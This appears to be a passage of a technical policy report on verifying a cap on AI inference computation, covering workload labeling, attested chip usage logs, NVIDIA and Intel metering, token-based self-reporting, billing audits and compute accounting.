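Labeling whole clusters therefore seems better than classifying work from moment to moment. The counters on the serving clusters would give the figure for the cap, and the detectors would only need to verify the labels.

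### Cases the rule has to settle

Some work is hard to label even when the verifier knows exactly what the chips are doing. Reinforcement learning is the largest such case. The model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), developers generate these answers with the same software they use to serve customers.

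Generating answers can take most of the time in reinforcement learning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in the main reinforcement-learning stage for two Cantonese reasoning models, generating answers took 81% of the time in a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can use 70% of the computing resources when answers reach 16,000 tokens.

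The share of operations can be much lower. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the total into three parts:

total = writing answers + updating the model + scoring

By the usual rules of thumb, a model uses two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on it. Leaving out scoring, writing accounts for 25% of the model operations if the developer trains once on every token the model writes, and 57% if the developer trains on only one answer in four.

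An inference cap would have to state whether this writing counts. The European Commission's training total includes all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, which appears to cover it. Aguirre's cap seems to cover it too, because *Keep the Future Human* defines the Inference Compute Rate for any series of outputs, whoever receives them. Both measures can apply, since the Commission's is a total and Aguirre's is a rate.

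If a cap leaves out the answers a model writes for training, the rule should require operators to report the three parts separately, because power readings are unlikely to distinguish them from serving. *SortedRL* notes that a large model can spend 15–20 minutes writing answers before each round of training. During that time, power draw may show no one-second rhythm.

Synthetic data is training material that models generate for other models. The Commission counts generating it as training only if the data stays private. A developer may not know in advance which text it will train on, and may later train on answers its models first generated for customers. The rule should therefore classify computation when it runs, so that an operator can't change its inference figure afterwards by finding a new use for the text.

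Internal testing could fall outside both the training and inference counts. The Commission's training total excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also excludes research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. If an inference cap covered only work for customers, none of this would be counted. The amounts can be large. Failed attempts took 775 of the 2,472 chip-hours that *CantoneseLLM v2* reports for its main reinforcement-learning stage, or almost a third. A rule would have to specify whether testing counts, and whether a company's own employees are users when they work with its models.

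A regulator could close these gaps by treating all work as inference unless the operator shows that it belongs in an exempt category. The operator would then have to keep records of what each cluster was doing and why, and those records could reveal a good deal about the operator's research.

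## Attested logs of usage

An operator can alter counter readings because they pass through software it controls. If the chip signed each reading with a key that the operator couldn't copy, a verifier would notice any later change. A series of these signed readings is an attested log. AI chips can already sign statements about their identity and the software that controls them, but no chip on the market appears to sign a record of how much it has computed.

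### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation uses a pair of linked numbers called a private key and a public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how this works on the H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each chip. It keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key.
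2. When the chip starts, it checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and refuses to run any other. It also stores measurements of the firmware and settings. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with an attestation key, which the key in the fuses certifies. An operator can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong nonce.
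4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

A verifier checks firmware by comparing its hash with the correct hash for that release. Usage can't be checked this way because it has no correct value to compare with. NVIDIA's attestation tool produces records that contain the nonce, the firmware and driver versions, the signed evidence and a certificate, but no field for the amount of computing.

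### Designing a usage log

A signature would prove only that a count came from the chip, not that it was correct, so the log also needs a reliable counter. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that users can reset a chip's existing performance counters, and they propose "secure meters" that the operator can't reset. For a cap in operations per second, the meter should count operations in each number format separately, which today's counters do only in part.

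The total must never fall, and the chip must keep it when the power is off. Flash memory can store it, but flash is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at intervals, perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that supplies enough power to save the latest value if the power fails. A chip without a capacitor could round its total up each time it starts. If an H100 saved its total once an hour, it would have to add up to an hour of work at full speed, or 3.6 × 10^18 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. This would overstate the work done by honest operators after a power cut, but nobody could lower the total by cutting the power.

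The counter's units also affect how soon it overflows. At 346 trillion operations per second, a 64-bit counter would overflow in about 15 hours if it counted every operation individually, but would last far longer than the chip if it counted them in units of a billion.

To take a reading, the verifier sends a nonce, and the chip signs its current total together with the nonce and returns it. The chip can't have signed the reading before the nonce arrived, so the verifier can time the reading with its own clock instead of relying on a clock on the chip, which an operator might tamper with. If the verifier sends nonces an hour apart and each reply arrives within ten seconds, the verifier knows the time between the readings to within ten seconds, or 0.3%. A rise of 1.25 × 10^18 operations in that hour means an average of about 347 trillion per second.

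Besides the total and the nonce, the signature should cover the chip's identity, the firmware measurements, an entry number and the hash of the previous entry. If an operator changes or removes an entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches the entry before it. The operator can therefore keep the full log on its own premises while the verifier keeps only the latest hash from each chip. At about a kilobyte per entry, hourly readings from 100,000 chips would take up 2.4 gigabytes a day.

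Hourly totals are enough for a cap on a whole cluster's computation. Tracing the computation behind individual outputs would require a more detailed log, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates at about 30 megabytes for a million sources.

### Gaps, resets and replaced chips

Because the total only rises, a missing entry can hide when a chip did its work but not how much it did. Suppose an H100 gives no readings for six hours, and the next reading shows that its total has risen by 7.1 × 10^18 operations. The chip averaged 33% of its 16-bit rating over the gap, but it could have done all the work in two hours at full speed. To enforce a cap on hourly averages, the verifier should assume the chip did the work in whichever two hours would make the site's total highest.

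An ordinary restart should leave the total unchanged or slightly higher. If the total falls, the meter is faulty or someone has tampered with it, and the verifier should assume the chip has run at full speed since its last valid entry.

Chips in large clusters regularly fail. When an operator replaces a chip, the verifier needs a closing entry from the old one and an opening entry from the new one. A chip that fails suddenly can't give a closing entry, so the verifier would assume it ran at full speed since its last reading. The operator should also hand over the dead chip. Otherwise, the operator could report a working chip as broken and keep using it.

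A log also can't show the work of chips that don't report to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes signed certificates for AI workloads, says a verifier must check that the operator hasn't deleted or hidden any certificates. It suggests that each chip check that the others in its cluster hold a certificate signed by the verifier. The verifier can also compare the logs with a registry of chips and records of network traffic.

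In the same proposal, the operator labels each workload as training or inference when loading it. Signing that label would prevent the operator from changing it later, but the operator could still choose a false label to begin with.

### NVIDIA signs the chip's state, not its usage

The closest existing product is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data center chips that combines attestation with usage data. It became generally available in May 2026. According to NVIDIA's announcement, an agent program on each server collects readings from DCGM and other tools and streams them to NVIDIA's cloud. Once a day or on request, the agent also obtains signed evidence from the chip, which NVIDIA's attestation service compares with the reference values.

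Only the attestation evidence appears to be signed. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent exports health data from a database on the server or writes it to ordinary CSV or JSON files. The agent's documentation mentions no signature on the usage figures, so an operator with administrator rights could edit the figures before the agent sends them.

The agent's code is public, so customers can see what it collects. But an operator could run a modified copy that reports lower usage. The attestation wouldn't reveal this because it checks the accelerator's configuration, not the agent.

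Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's two newest generations of chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can send usage data but not attestation evidence. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* limits this attestation to systems that are not in confidential computing mode, so nothing protects the agent from the machine's owner.

NVIDIA built the service to help operators find faults and idle chips, not to catch cheating. It could also help a verifier confirm that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. But when NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, the company said that using it was optional and that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. NVIDIA might regard a compulsory meter as breaking that promise.

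### The conflict with privacy

In confidential computing mode, the server's main processor runs software in a protected virtual machine, which the server's owner can't read or change. If the agent, which is otherwise unprotected, ran there, the processor could attest the agent's code, and the agent could sign the usage figures.

Confidential computing mode turns off the H100's performance counters. Nertney explains that someone could use them to infer what a program is doing on the chip. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption and allows access to the counters, but chips in this mode fail attestation (NVIDIA, 2025). A regulator could perhaps write its own rule to accept them, since the attestation evidence identifies the mode. But customers would then lose protection against someone using the counters to infer what their programs are doing, which confidential computing mode is meant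 to prevent.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) similarly concludes that the mode keeps the workload confidential and provides some basic protection for monitoring data, but doesn't guarantee an account of the resources used.

It is unclear whether newer chips have the same restriction. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, which cover Blackwell, list dozens of functions that don't work in confidential computing mode but don't mention the counters. But they still describe a separate developer mode, which suggests that the counters are otherwise off. No public NVIDIA document appears to specify whether Rubin has the restriction.

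Blackwell does remove Hopper's limits on protecting several accelerators together. On Hopper, full confidential computing mode allows only one accelerator per protected virtual machine, and a related mode for eight accelerators leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. In April 2026, Ansari still considered this the main limitation of NVIDIA's protected hardware, since large models run on many chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system that also encrypts the links between accelerators and lets an outside verifier check the main processor and the accelerators together.

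As with unsigned counter readings, hourly totals would be enough to enforce a cap and would reveal little. The chip could keep its counters running in confidential computing mode but let only a secure processor on the chip read them. That processor would add up the operations and release one signed total an hour. It would have to reject more frequent requests, or an operator could get detailed readings by requesting a total every millisecond.

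The chip could also round the total, for example to the nearest 10^16 operations. The hourly figure for a chip averaging 346 trillion operations per second would then be off by at most 0.8%. The errors would not build up, because the chip would round the running total and not each hour's increase. If one customer rented the whole chip, the total would still show how heavily that customer had used it.

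The H100's hardware disables the counters, so a firmware update may not be enough to add this feature. NVIDIA would have to make the change even on later chips, because they run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

### Intel's meter certificate

Intel has already designed processors that record their own usage. Under its Intel On Demand scheme, customers could pay, either once or according to use, to unlock extra functions in Xeon server processors. The processors recorded usage in a "meter certificate", and Intel (2022) published the certificate's format.

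| Part of the record | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 4 | The letters MTDB |
| Version | 4 | Which set of counters the record uses |
| Processor number | 8 | The processor's inventory number |
| Counter unit | 4 | Length of one count in milliseconds, normally 1,000 |
| Length | 4 | Size of the counter data that follows |
| Reserved | 8 | Not used |
| Reference counter | 8 | A label and a running total of time switched on |
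| Each metered feature | 8 | A four-character code and its count |

A record of three features takes only 64 bytes. At one count per second, each counter would run for 136 years before overflowing. The reference counter never decreases, so an auditor could compare it with the calendar to see how long the processor had been switched off.

The record is unsigned, so an auditor could ask the processor for a signed hash of the memory that holds the record and check that it matches a hash of the record. This exchange uses SPDM, an industry protocol that NVIDIA's attestation also follows. *platform/x86/intel/sdsi* (Box, 2022) made the certificate available in Linux as a read-only file.

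Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel ended the scheme, archiving the supporting code in November 2025 and removing most of the documents from its website. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits already in processors they had bought. It is unclear whether many customers used the scheme.

These objections were commercial, and nothing in the report suggests the meter itself failed. The format would need changes to support a cap on AI, because its counters record time instead of operations and its records don't link to one another. But the meter shows that a chip maker can build usage metering into an ordinary server processor.

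### Signing measurements in software

*S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to sign usage measurements without adding a meter to the hardware. The system is for cloud services that run short programs and bill for fractions of a second. The customer's program runs in an enclave, an area of an Intel processor that protects code and data from the machine's owner. Other code in the enclave measures the program's computing time, memory use and network traffic, and signs the results. In standard tests, the measurement slowed programs by less than 6.3%.

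The hardest part was measuring time, because the owner controls the operating system, which can alter the clock reading or pause the enclave. Alder and colleagues therefore ran a timer beside the customer's program. The timer repeats a loop of known length and counts the completed passes. If the operating system interrupts the program, the processor cancels the current pass, so the customer doesn't pay for the pause.

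The operating system can also interrupt the timer, which makes the count too low. Alder and colleagues accept this because a cloud company that interferes with the timer only reduces its own income. Under a cap, however, an operator would gain by interrupting the timer as often as possible. A log used to enforce a cap therefore has to count any unaccounted-for time as full use.

S-FaaS also keeps the measuring code separate from the customer's program, so that customers can't tamper with the measurements to lower their bills. An AI data center that rents out chips needs the same separation, because a customer might help the operator hide work. But S-FaaS measures only the server's main processor, so it couldn't count the operations on an accelerator.

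### Whom the verifier has to trust

Anyone who relies on NVIDIA's attestation has to trust NVIDIA at almost every step. The company installs the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and usually checks the evidence. Even Intel's attestation service forwards evidence from NVIDIA chips to NVIDIA, and can't return a result if NVIDIA's service is down. Sites without an internet connection can check evidence locally, but Nertney warns that their lists of revoked certificates may be out of date.

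A dishonest manufacturer, or a thief who stole its signing keys, could approve firmware that undercounts operations. An American regulator might accept that risk, but a foreign government might not. Outsiders also have few ways to examine the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) concludes from indirect evidence that a small processor called SEC2 produces the attestation report on NVIDIA's chips, but a speaker at NVIDIA's conference in 2023 had named a different one.

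O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own private key, so that no outside copy ever exists. They consider it less secure to create the key elsewhere and delete the copy. NVIDIA destroys copies during manufacture, which seems to carry the same risk. Ansari reports that some designers want to use open designs for the security processor so that anyone can inspect them.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a way to identify a chip by small differences in the timing of its memory. The method does not need a manufacturer's key, but it establishes only which chip is running and where, not how much it computes.

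Physical security is another weakness. O'Gara and colleagues find that today's protected hardware isn't designed to withstand an untrusted operator with unsupervised access. Ansari argues that making tampering impossible is unrealistic, so governments should aim for hardware on which it leaves visible traces. Inspectors would then have to visit regularly to look for those traces.

### What new hardware would need

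Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototypes, and compares three designs. The cheapest adapts the performance counters already on chips. Chip makers designed these counters for debugging, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined cheat, though suitable for domestic rules with cooperative companies.

The second design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each contains fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. They offer redundancy, but no single enclosure protects them all.

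The third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Ansari prefers this design for international agreements. It is easier to protect, but the whole system fails if someone defeats it. No one has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure meter and a small signing module could be enough to measure usage, without a protected environment that can run any program. They also list open questions for any design, including which quantities to count and how to combine signed reports from many chips into a reliable total for a cluster.

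Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Until then, data centers would contain both metered and unmetered chips. If a verifier counted each unmetered chip at its full rated speed, 40,000 older H100s would count as 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is almost 80% of Aguirre's cap before any new chips are counted. Operators would therefore have a strong reason to replace old chips or to offer other evidence of what those chips were doing.

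## What providers report themselves

A company that sells access to a language model already counts tokens, because many of its customers pay by the token. It also knows how many parameters the model uses to process each token. The company can estimate its rate of computation from these two numbers, without new hardware or an on-site inspector. Self-reporting is therefore the cheapest method to introduce, but it gives the company the most control over the result.

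### From tokens to operations

The standard calculation is

operations per second ≈ tokens per second × (2 × active parameters + attention)

Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may be a small part of the total. The factor of two accounts for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter.

In each layer's attention step, the model compares the new token with every earlier one and then combines the results. The number of operations this takes per layer is about 4 × width × the number of earlier tokens, where width is how many numbers the attention step uses to represent a token.

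In a model with 50 billion active parameters, 60 layers and a width of 8,000, the parameters require 10^11 operations per token. When the conversation already holds 6,000 tokens, about the length of the average OpenRouter request, attention adds 1.2 × 10^10 operations, or 12%. At 100,000 tokens, which an agent working on a large program can easily reach, attention adds 1.9 × 10^11 and nearly triples the total. Attention adds less in some models because most of their layers apply it only to recent tokens. A regulator can leave attention out for short chats but not for long documents.

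In *I/O 2026*, the text of a speech, Google's chief executive says the company processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (Pichai, 2026), or about 1.2 billion a second. If each token used 50 billion active parameters, Google's models would perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, not counting attention. That is slightly more than Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s.

The 50 billion is an assumption, since the speech gives no parameter counts, and the result moves in direct proportion to it.

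| Assumed active parameters | Implied rate (FLOP/s) | Share of Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.4 × 10^19 | 24% |
| 20 billion | 4.9 × 10^19 | 49% |
| 41 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 100% |
| 50 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 122% |
| 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 244% |
| 200 billion | 4.9 × 10^20 | 487% |

The calculation also treats everything Google runs as one system, which a rule might not do. The result is a monthly average. If traffic peaks at 1.7 times the average, as in the *ROSE* study, a company whose monthly average is 60% of the cap will exceed the cap in its busiest hours.

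### What the formula misses or counts twice

Reused prompts are probably the largest source of overstatement. When a customer sends the same long document again, the model skips most of the work of processing it, but a token total may still include the document. Suppose a request has 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens, and the provider has already stored results for 80% of the prompt. The model processes only 1,680 tokens, so a formula that uses all 6,000 overstates the parameter operations 3.6 times. Attention computation shrinks less, because the model must still compare new tokens with the stored ones. Google's published total doesn't separate reused tokens. If they made up half of it, the estimate at 50 billion parameters would fall to 6 × 10^19, well under the cap.

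Counting only visible output misses the long hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 600-token answer, the count includes only a sixth of the tokens generated. Providers usually record reasoning tokens for billing, but adding that number to the output count can count some tokens twice, because some services return part of the reasoning to the user and include it in both numbers.

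Discarded drafts also make the estimate too low. If a small model drafts four tokens, and the large model accepts two and adds one of its own, the customer receives three tokens but the large model has processed five. The estimate is then 40% too low, even without counting the small model's work.

One answer may also involve several models. A service can send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, and use others to screen for abuse. The active parameter count should then be an average weighted by tokens. If 90% of tokens went to a model with 10 billion active parameters and 10% to one with 200 billion, the average would be 29 billion, and Google's total would imply 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Business decisions change this mix from month to month. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that from October 9 Google limited free accounts in its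 Gemini app to Flash-Lite, removing the Flash and Pro models. A regulator still using September's average would probably have overstated the computation for those users.

When one company resells another's model, both may report the same tokens. The rule has to specify which company counts them, and the one that runs the chips seems the obvious choice.

A usable report would therefore list, for each model, the number of new prompt tokens, reused prompt tokens, output tokens (including reasoning), and rejected draft tokens. It would also give operations per token at several conversation lengths. Companies often treat a model's size as a trade secret, but a regulator could receive these figures in confidence, and they reveal less than the full design. The formula gives model operations, so a cap on executed operations would still need a correction for padding.

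### Two honest miscounts

A company can accidentally get this calculation wrong. In NVIDIA's clusters, Pedersen and colleagues found two groups of training jobs whose software had badly overstated the computation performed. They noticed only because they could compare the software's figures with the hardware counters.

The larger error was in the 288-chip job mentioned earlier. Its software reported 54% utilization, which made it look like one of the most efficient jobs in the fleet, but the counters showed 26%. The job was training a 16-billion-parameter model built from experts, in the style of the Chinese company DeepSeek. To reduce computation, the model compressed the data for each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. The software's formula was based on the experts processing all 2,048, so it overstated the size of their multiplications by a factor of about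 four.

The other jobs trained a model with 8 billion parameters that alternated between four kinds of layer: attention, Mamba (which keeps track of earlier text with less computation), ordinary dense layers and groups of experts. The team's version of the software had no formula for this mixture, so it counted the computation of both an attention layer and a dense layer for every layer. It reported 24.5% utilization, while the counters measured 15.6%. After engineers gave each type of layer its own formula, the software reported 17.8–18.0% for a later run of a similar model, and the counters measured 18.5–18.7%.

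Both formulas had worked for older designs, but nobody updated them when the design changed. Pedersen and colleagues say that researchers understandably care more about a model's quality than about accurate accounting, and may lack the expertise to maintain the formula. Developers of the newest models are the most likely to change the design, and they are also the companies a cap targets.

These were training jobs, but a formula for inference has to describe the same layers. It can also understate the computation, which is the dangerous kind of error. If a model ran its text through the same layers twice, a formula of two operations per parameter would count only half the operations. Leaving out recomputation caused a similar understatement for NVIDIA's image and video model.

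A regulator could catch most such errors with a short test. The operator would run a known number of tokens through the model on a few chips while an inspector read the counters. If the formula and the counters differed by more than padding could explain, the operator would have to correct the formula before using it. Every new model, and every major change to an old one, would need its own test.

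### What companies disclose

Companies today publish far less than such a report would contain. Google's token totals are the most detailed series in these sources. According to Pichai, Google's models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Google also reports traffic through its APIs, the connections that let other companies' software use its models. Rijo gives the quarterly figures: 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then more than 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and, in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 32 billion.

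If the model has 50 billion active parameters, that API traffic alone would use about 5.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, over half of Aguirre's cap. Traffic rose 40% in the latest quarter. At that rate, a company at 72% of the cap could exceed it three months later, which is a reason to ask for frequent reports.

Google publishes these numbers to show how popular its products are, and it can change what they cover or stop publishing them. The numbers are also loosely rounded. Going from 22 billion to 32 billion is a 45% increase, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports 40%. Rounding could explain the difference, but a regulator checking a company close to a limit would need the exact numbers.

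Other companies announce their capacity in gigawatts, which measure the electrical power a site can draw. Epoch AI used this kind of figure to estimate how many chips OpenAI has. If 90% of a gigawatt reaches servers rated at 10.2 kW with eight H100s each, it can run about 700,000 H100s, with a combined rated speed of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. These chips would perform 7.7 × 10^19 operations per second at 11% utilization and about 2.8 × 10^20 at 40%. The first figure is below the cap and the second is almost three times the cap, so a site's capacity in gigawatts isn't enough to tell whether its computation exceeds it.

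### What the law requires

Governments are mostly asking about energy. Most recently, on November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, proposed an annual survey of data centers. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every US data center whose computing equipment is designed for at least one megawatt. The EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking almost nine hours to prepare. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form still needs federal approval.

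One megawatt can power about 780 H100s, whose combined rated speed is just under the 10^18 FLOP/s at which Aguirre's stricter verification begins. The survey would therefore cover any single site large enough to matter for his cap. But the notice describes the questions only as covering energy use and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", without listing them or stating whether companies have to answer.

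In March, EIA (2026) announced pilot surveys covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The topics included electricity consumption, energy sources, site characteristics and "server metrics", which could mean anything from the number of servers to how busy they are. EIA wrote in a letter to senators that it planned to develop a mandatory survey after evaluating the pilots, so these topics give some idea of what that survey might cover.

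Companies may resist a survey. As Kearney reported for Reuters, the agency halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners after two of them sued, calling it rushed and invasive. Even a mandatory survey might not help enforce a cap. Under a law that protects the confidentiality of statistical data, the agency would publish only totals, and a regulator probably couldn't use one company's answers against it.

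The European Union's reporting rules come closest to measuring computation. Under a regulation the Commission adopted in 2024, data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report their energy use, water use, waste heat, server capacity and data traffic every year. Server capacity is a rating of how much computing the equipment could do. Neither this regulation, the energy and water bill before Congress, nor California's law on advanced AI appears to require data centers to report how many operations their chips performed.

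Energy reports could still provide a check on reported token counts. If a company reports falling token counts while its electricity use doubles, the discrepancy needs an explanation, which may be a new training run.

### Checking reports against bills and accounts

An operator under a cap wants to report few tokens to the regulator but bill its customers for many. An auditor can use this conflict by picking customers at random, getting their bills directly from them, and looking for each bill in the operator's token log. If 1% of bills are missing from the log, a random sample of 299 bills has a 95% chance of including at least one missing bill. To escape this check, the operator would have to give up the revenue or persuade its customers to lie.

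The bills may be too high, since customers can rarely check the number of tokens they pay for. For a cap, this error is fairly harmless because it overstates the operator's use.

The more serious weakness is that most use may never be billed by the token. In May 2026 Google's APIs handled roughly 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 0.8 quadrillion a month. That is a quarter of the company's total, if the total includes them. Much of the rest presumably came from search, free apps and flat-rate subscriptions. Google's own staff were also using more than three trillion tokens a day in its developer tools, up from half a trillion in March, and they receive no bill that an outsider could collect. For free services, the verifier could open ordinary accounts, send a known number of requests and check that the log includes all of them. This would reveal a log that omits a fixed share of traffic,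 but not one that omits a product the verifier did not test.

An auditor can also estimate the same total from financial records, by dividing revenue by price to get the number of tokens. But prices differ between models and between kinds of token. For example, $10 million of revenue means 10 trillion tokens at $1 per million tokens, but only 2 trillion at $5 per million. The auditor therefore needs the internal ledger, with sales broken down by model and type of token. Public accounts lack this detail. Rijo notes that Alphabet's latest results don't even give revenue for the Gemini app. A company's financial auditors already examine the ledger, and falsifying it would mean deceiving investors and tax authorities as well as the AI regulator.

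Penalties have to be large compared with what an operator gains by cheating. Suppose a company exceeds a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s by 10%, using a model that needs 10^11 operations per token. The excess produces 100 million tokens a second, or 8.6 trillion a day, which would bring in $8.6 million a day before costs at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. A fine of $1 million a day, the maximum in the energy and water bill, would be a modest business expense. If an audit had a one in five chance of catching the company, the fine would have to be more than five times the profit to deter it. A better rule would set the fine as a multiple of the revenue from the excess, and count chips at their full rated speed wherever an operator can't support its figures.

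### Verifiable token billing

Checking bills one by one works badly when a request passes through several companies. A customer's AI agent may make dozens of model calls, and a marketplace may choose a different provider for each, but the customer sees one answer and one total. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that the marketplace could count one genuine receipt twice and leave another out. An auditor who checks the signature on every receipt and adds up the charges would not detect this.

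Their system, TokenProv, published in November 2026, links the whole chain with signatures:

1. The customer signs an authorization that sets out which providers and models are acceptable and how much the agent may spend.
2. Whenever the agent passes a call to the marketplace, or the marketplace passes it to a provider, both sides sign a record of the handoff and keep a copy.
3. The provider signs a receipt for each call. It states the charge and gives separate counts for new prompt tokens, reused tokens, tokens newly stored for reuse, reasoning tokens and output tokens.
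4. An auditor checks that every call a provider accepted has exactly one receipt, then recalculates the bill.

The handoff records make omissions visible. If the marketplace drops a call from the bill, the provider still has a record signed by the marketplace and can send it directly to the auditor. A regulator enforcing a cap would also need to find omitted calls. The receipts also separate new prompt tokens from reused ones, as the formula requires, and refer to a registered fingerprint of the model. A regulator that knew the operations per token for each registered model could calculate model operations from the receipts, but it would still miss rejected drafts, which the receipts don't count separately.

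Du and colleagues tested the system on five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Throughput was 94–107% of an unprotected service's, a range that mostly reflects variation between runs, and the checks added 54–66 milliseconds to the customer's wait for each request. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts in 100 rounds of simulated attacks, in which the attacker could sign false records and learn from each rejection. Each request of eight calls left about 140 kilobytes of evidence, so a service handling a billion such requests a day would have to store over 140 terabytes daily.

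Signatures alone don't show that the provider processed the tokens it lists. To check that, the design needs either protected hardware that attests to the program it runs or a cryptographic proof. Proofs are slow to produce, so the provider can commit to the underlying data in the receipt and produce the proof only if an auditor asks. The commitment prevents the provider from changing the data after it learns which calls the auditor has picked. For a request of eight calls, deferring the proof cut the time the protocol added during serving from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

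But the proofs in these tests cover only the accounting. They show that the charge follows from the token counts and that the records belong to the same request. They don't show that the named model ran or that it processed that many tokens, so the tested version relies on the provider to report both truthfully. The tests of protected hardware measured only how long it takes to sign a receipt with a protected key.

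*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a related system that runs the marketplace's software in protected hardware, where it signs a record of which provider answered and what the call should cost. Here too, the token counts in the record come from the provider. The record also includes the response's length in bytes, so an auditor could tell if the visible output was much longer or shorter than reported, but this check would miss hidden reasoning.

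Collusion is a bigger problem for a cap. In Du and colleagues' tests, the auditor caught the marketplace and the provider every time they colluded, because the agent's software still held a signed handoff that contradicted their account. But the auditor accepted all 500 false accounts when the agent's software and the marketplace jointly hid calls, and all 500 when all three agreed on one consistent set of records.

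Such a conspiracy may be unlikely in a billing dispute, since the three are often separate companies with their own interests, but it could be the usual situation under a cap. When someone uses the Gemini app, Google supplies the app, chooses the model and runs it on its own chips, so Google would sign every record. The customer sees only the request, the answer and perhaps a flat monthly charge, none of which shows how many tokens were used to produce the answer.

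## Independent checks that protect models and customer data

When one company supplies the app, the model and the chips, it signs every record of its own usage. To settle a dispute, a verifier would want the prompts, the answers and the model's parameters so it could rerun requests and count the operations. But the parameters are the company's most valuable secret, and the prompts may include medical records or classified documents. Some AI companies also let customers opt out of having their prompts stored, so the prompts may be gone when the verifier asks for them.

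*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, considers asking developers for two estimates of training computation, one from the hardware and one from the model's design. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the study treats only a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible. It acknowledges that comparing the estimates can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. A direct check requires access to the hardware, and several proposals would give a verifier that access without exposing models or customer data.

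### Compute accounting

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, relies on compute accounting, in which the verifier works out how much computing the known chips did in a period and checks that the operator's declared uses cover nearly all of it. An unexplained remainder counts as a finding even if nobody knows what the chips were doing.

The simplest version counts the hours in which chips were active, using electricity meters on the servers, and compares them with the hours the declared work should have taken:

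chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (rated operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose an operator has 200,000 H100s, all active for a month, and declares an average of 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilization of 25%, that work needs about 162,000 chips, which leaves 38,000 unaccounted for. At full rated speed, those chips could have added 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or 7.6 × 10^19 in 8-bit. The 8-bit work would bring the operator's total above Aguirre's cap.

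The verifier should assume a high utilization, because an operator that runs its declared work more efficiently than the verifier expects can use the spare chips for hidden work. But this assumption can make an honest, less efficient operator look suspicious. If the same operator achieved only 16% utilization, it would have performed 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and a verifier assuming 25% could not account for 36% of its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilization achievable in practice for each kind of work and helping inefficient operators to reach it. That is difficult for inference, where utilization depends on customers' requests.

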